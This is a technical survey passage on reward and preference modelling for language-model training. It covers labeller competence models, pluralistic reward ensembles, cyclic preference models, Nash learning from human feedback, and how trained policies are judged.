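Another modification keeps one reward function but lets some labellers follow it more closely than others. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each crowdworker k a competence c_k and estimate it together with the rewards:

P(worker k prefers A to B) = σ(c_k (r(A) − r(B)))

A worker with a competence of zero answers at random, and one with a negative competence tends to choose the worse response. Pooling such workers with others distorts the spacing of the rewards. If half the workers have a competence of 2 and half have a competence of 0, a reward gap of 1 produces a pooled win rate of 69% and a fitted gap of 0.80. A reward gap of 3 produces a pooled win rate of 75% and a fitted gap of 1.09, which is only 1.4 times the first fitted gap although the true gap is three times as large.

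Shejole and colleagues report that their method beats several baselines on real and synthetic data and copes with both spammers and hostile workers. The method needs a record of who gave each label. It also relies on the assumption that workers are mostly better than chance, because reversing the sign of every reward and every competence leaves all the win rates unchanged.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend Bradley-Terry in a similar way to juries of LLM judges, whose reliability varies from task to task. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) does the same for human raters. It also warns that the MM algorithm, which always finds the best fit for basic Bradley-Terry, can settle on a local optimum once the model includes features such as ties. The gradient-based methods widely used in practice do not guarantee the best fit.

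These methods deal best with mistakes that differ between labellers. If all the labellers favour long answers, their agreement makes them look reliable. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, instead adjusts Bradley-Terry for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given what they know and can judge. In its test, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. This approach relies even more heavily on r*, because it treats some labels as departures from the annotator's true preferences, and the evidence for those departures has to come from outside the labels.

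### Several rewards in place of one

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning alongside their Borda-count theorem. It uses nearly the same formula as the ordinal model, but they interpret a wide distribution as a sign of hidden context, such as annotators with different aims. In their jailbreak test, judging responses by the low end of the distribution instead of its average made the pooled model less likely to prefer harmful answers. This shows that the spread is useful for cautious decisions, but not that it helps predict labels more accurately.

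The distributions don't show which values go together in one person. In the earlier 70/30 example, 70% of annotators value A at 1 and B at 0, and 30% value A at 0 and B at 10. Drawing the two values independently, as the formula does, makes A higher 49% of the time and equal to B 21% of the time. With ties split evenly, A's win rate is 59.5%, below its real rate of 70%. To reproduce the labels, the fitted distributions have to differ from the true ones.

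*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids this by keeping several complete reward functions. The aim is for the share of functions that rank A above B to match the share of annotators who prefer A:

Σ w_k · [r_k(A) > r_k(B)] = share of annotators who prefer A

The weights w_k add up to 1, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. Three equally weighted functions with the rankings from Condorcet's paradox reproduce its two-to-one majorities exactly.

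The paper proves that a small ensemble without outliers can represent diverse preferences accurately, and its practical method improved calibration. A calibrated ensemble need not correspond to real groups of people, because different populations can split the same way on every pair. The developer must also decide how to train one policy on rewards that disagree. Chawla and colleagues' mixture, fitted to language models' choices, has the same limitation, although it usually predicted held-out win rates at least as well as a single ordering.

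### Fitting as density estimation

Dumoulin and colleagues offer a way to see what goes wrong when one reward stands in for several annotators. For an annotator who follows Luce's rule, the fitted reward estimates, as noted earlier, the logarithm of a probability distribution p* implicit in the annotator's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B))

A developer could sample responses from this distribution directly instead of searching for the response with the highest reward.

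In one simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who gave each label. The fitted model selects lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. In a version with three temperatures, the first annotator's distribution gives cold coffee 80%, lukewarm 19% and hot 1%, and the second's is the reverse. In the pooled labels, lukewarm beats each alternative 57% of the time, because each annotator strongly prefers it to the temperature they like least. The fitted distribution gives lukewarm 40%, although the average of the two annotators' distributions gives it only 19%.

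Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in text. They used two language models as annotators, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50. A model trained on their pooled preferences generated medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would. When the labels came from a single simulated annotator that favoured both short and long sentences, the trained model generated both. Modelling the two annotators separately, without knowing which one gave each label, worked in the coffee example but failed for text.

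Interpreting preferences as probabilities of text is also difficult because the probability of a long sentence is a product of many factors below 1, so it is usually much lower than that of a short one. Under Luce's rule, the annotator trained only on long sentences preferred short ones to long ones 97% of the time. Adjusting each probability for length reduced this to 5%. The learned reward can therefore estimate p* well only if the developer knows how the annotator turns p* into choices.

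### Models that can represent cycles

A network that takes both responses at once can learn any pattern of preferences, including cycles, but comparing K responses with each other takes on the order of K² runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce this to K runs by giving each response a short list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B:

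P(A preferred to B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

One model gives each response two numbers and sets the probability that A beats B to σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁). If the second number is 1 for every response, this becomes σ(a₁ − b₁), which is Bradley-Terry. If both numbers can vary, each response is a point on a plane, and preferences can form a cycle. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced counterclockwise around a circle of radius 0.89 centered at the origin, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about two times in three. Larger versions of the model give each response more pairs of numbers.

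To test this general preference model, Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on several qualities. They used a different quality to decide each comparison, so that A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100% of the labels in every dataset, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50% and 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle right, so Bradley-Terry could not have exceeded 67%. The result confirms that the general preference model can learn cycles, but because the researchers constructed the cycles, it isn't evidence that they occur in ordinary preference labels.

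Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness of the two-number version. It can't represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all three, because the members of a cycle surround the centre of the circle, while a response can beat only those in one half. More numbers solve the problem for some cycles but not all. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary reward:

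P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term)

On artificial data with a cycle and one dominant response, the hybrid learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the general preference model.

The gains are much smaller on ordinary preference data. Both teams trained on the same collection of about 80,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Huang and colleagues retrained every model and also tested on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. The table shows the best result among the sizes each team tried.

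| Benchmark and base model | Trained by | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | |
| | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 | |
| | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
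| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The general preference model's original 7.4-point gain over the Bradley-Terry baseline fell to 1.2 points after retraining, mainly because the baseline improved by almost 5 points. On RewardBench 2, the general preference model had no advantage with the larger base model.

The hybrid leads in every row where it appears, but its margins are about as large as the effects of minor design choices. For example, removing the component that adjusts the strength of the cyclic term to the prompt lowered the best Gemma hybrid's score from 57.6 to 56.5, almost level with the general preference model. The same change raised the score of one of the larger hybrids. Huang and colleagues also stress the hybrid's results on questions with several equally valid answers, where it scored 74.5% with Llama and both rivals scored 73.5%. Those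 percentages match 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102, a difference of one question.

It is also unclear whether gains on these benchmarks come from modelling cycles. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks a known good answer over known bad ones, which a single reward function could do perfectly. The extra numbers add few parameters to a model with billions, but they may still make training easier. The cyclic term also does not measure how cyclic the preferences are. It would be purely cyclic if the responses' numbers averaged zero, but in one trained hybrid they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so the term probably carried part of the ranking.

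### Policies that no other policy beats

If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response to train towards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* therefore looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

P(π beats π′) is the probability that a response drawn from π is preferred to one drawn from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the preferences follow Bradley-Terry and any policy is allowed, a policy that always writes the response with the highest reward is an equilibrium.

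The two approaches can produce different policies when preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are equal, so a policy trained on them with a KL penalty stays at its reference. If the reference writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a rival that always writes C beats it 62% of the time. The Nash equilibrium without a KL penalty writes each response a third of the time, and no rival beats it more than half the time. With the penalty, Nash learning would also stay closer to the reference.

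When the cycle is uneven, the equilibrium can favor a response that does not have the highest fitted reward. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time each. A has the highest average win rate and the highest fitted reward, but the equilibrium policy produces C with probability 2/3 and A and B with probability 1/6 each. C gets the most weight because it beats A, even though C's average win rate is 50%. Always producing A is better unless the developer cares more about the win rate against the strongest opponent than about the average win rate.

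The paper's main argument is that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. In one example, the combined preferences of three types of people form a cycle over three responses. If the types' shares are 30%, 35% and 35%, maximising the fitted reward always gives the first response, whereas the equilibrium gives the three responses with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%. The equilibrium is also less sensitive to the mix of people. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, maximising the reward always gives the second response instead, while the equilibrium probabilities change by only a few percentage points. The fitted reward gaps are very small in both cases, so a KL penalty would also prevent most of this jump.

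The policy and an opponent policy each write a response. In one version of the algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one. A preference model estimates the chance that the policy's response wins, and reinforcement learning uses this estimate as the reward. Each step still has a reward, but it changes as the opponent changes.

### Trained policies and their judges

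Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested whether better preference models lead to better policies, using self-play methods that move towards an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues measured how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred a policy's answers to a reference model's. After three rounds, policies trained with the general preference model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four settings, by up to 4 points, but their answers were also longer. The policies trained with Bradley-Terry had higher length-corrected win rates in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

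Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that Bradley-Terry and the general preference model had almost the same length-corrected scores after three rounds. The scores were 40.1 and 40.3, respectively, with preference models based on Gemma, and 40.6 and 41.1 with those based on Llama. On a test of multi-turn conversation, the general preference model's policies scored 7.70 and 7.55, below both Bradley-Terry's (8.08 and 7.99) and the model before training (8.07). The hybrid had a length-corrected score of 43.0 with Gemma but only 40.6 with Llama.

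Their best length-corrected scores, 44.8 with Gemma and 41.9 with Llama, came from a schedule that gradually shifts weight from the hybrid's ordinary reward to its cyclic term. In round t, it multiplies the ordinary reward by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic term has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its normal weight in the third and last. With Llama, reversing the schedule so that training began with the cyclic term alone lowered the score to 38.7. The most successful policies were thus trained mainly on the part of the model that assumes a reward.

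To check GPT-4o-mini as a judge, Huang and colleagues had one person evaluate 500 pairs of answers, and that person agreed with it on 88% of them. The published figures don't break this agreement down by training method, so the judge could still favour one method's style by a point or two.

Both teams' main scores are also win rates against one reference model, which put policies back on a single scale and can't show whether a policy beats one rival but loses to another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* avoids this by comparing its trained summarisation models with each other, including one trained on an ordinary reward. The judge was again a language model, PaLM 2 Large. A direct test of the equilibrium's advantage would have people judge every pairing of several policies.
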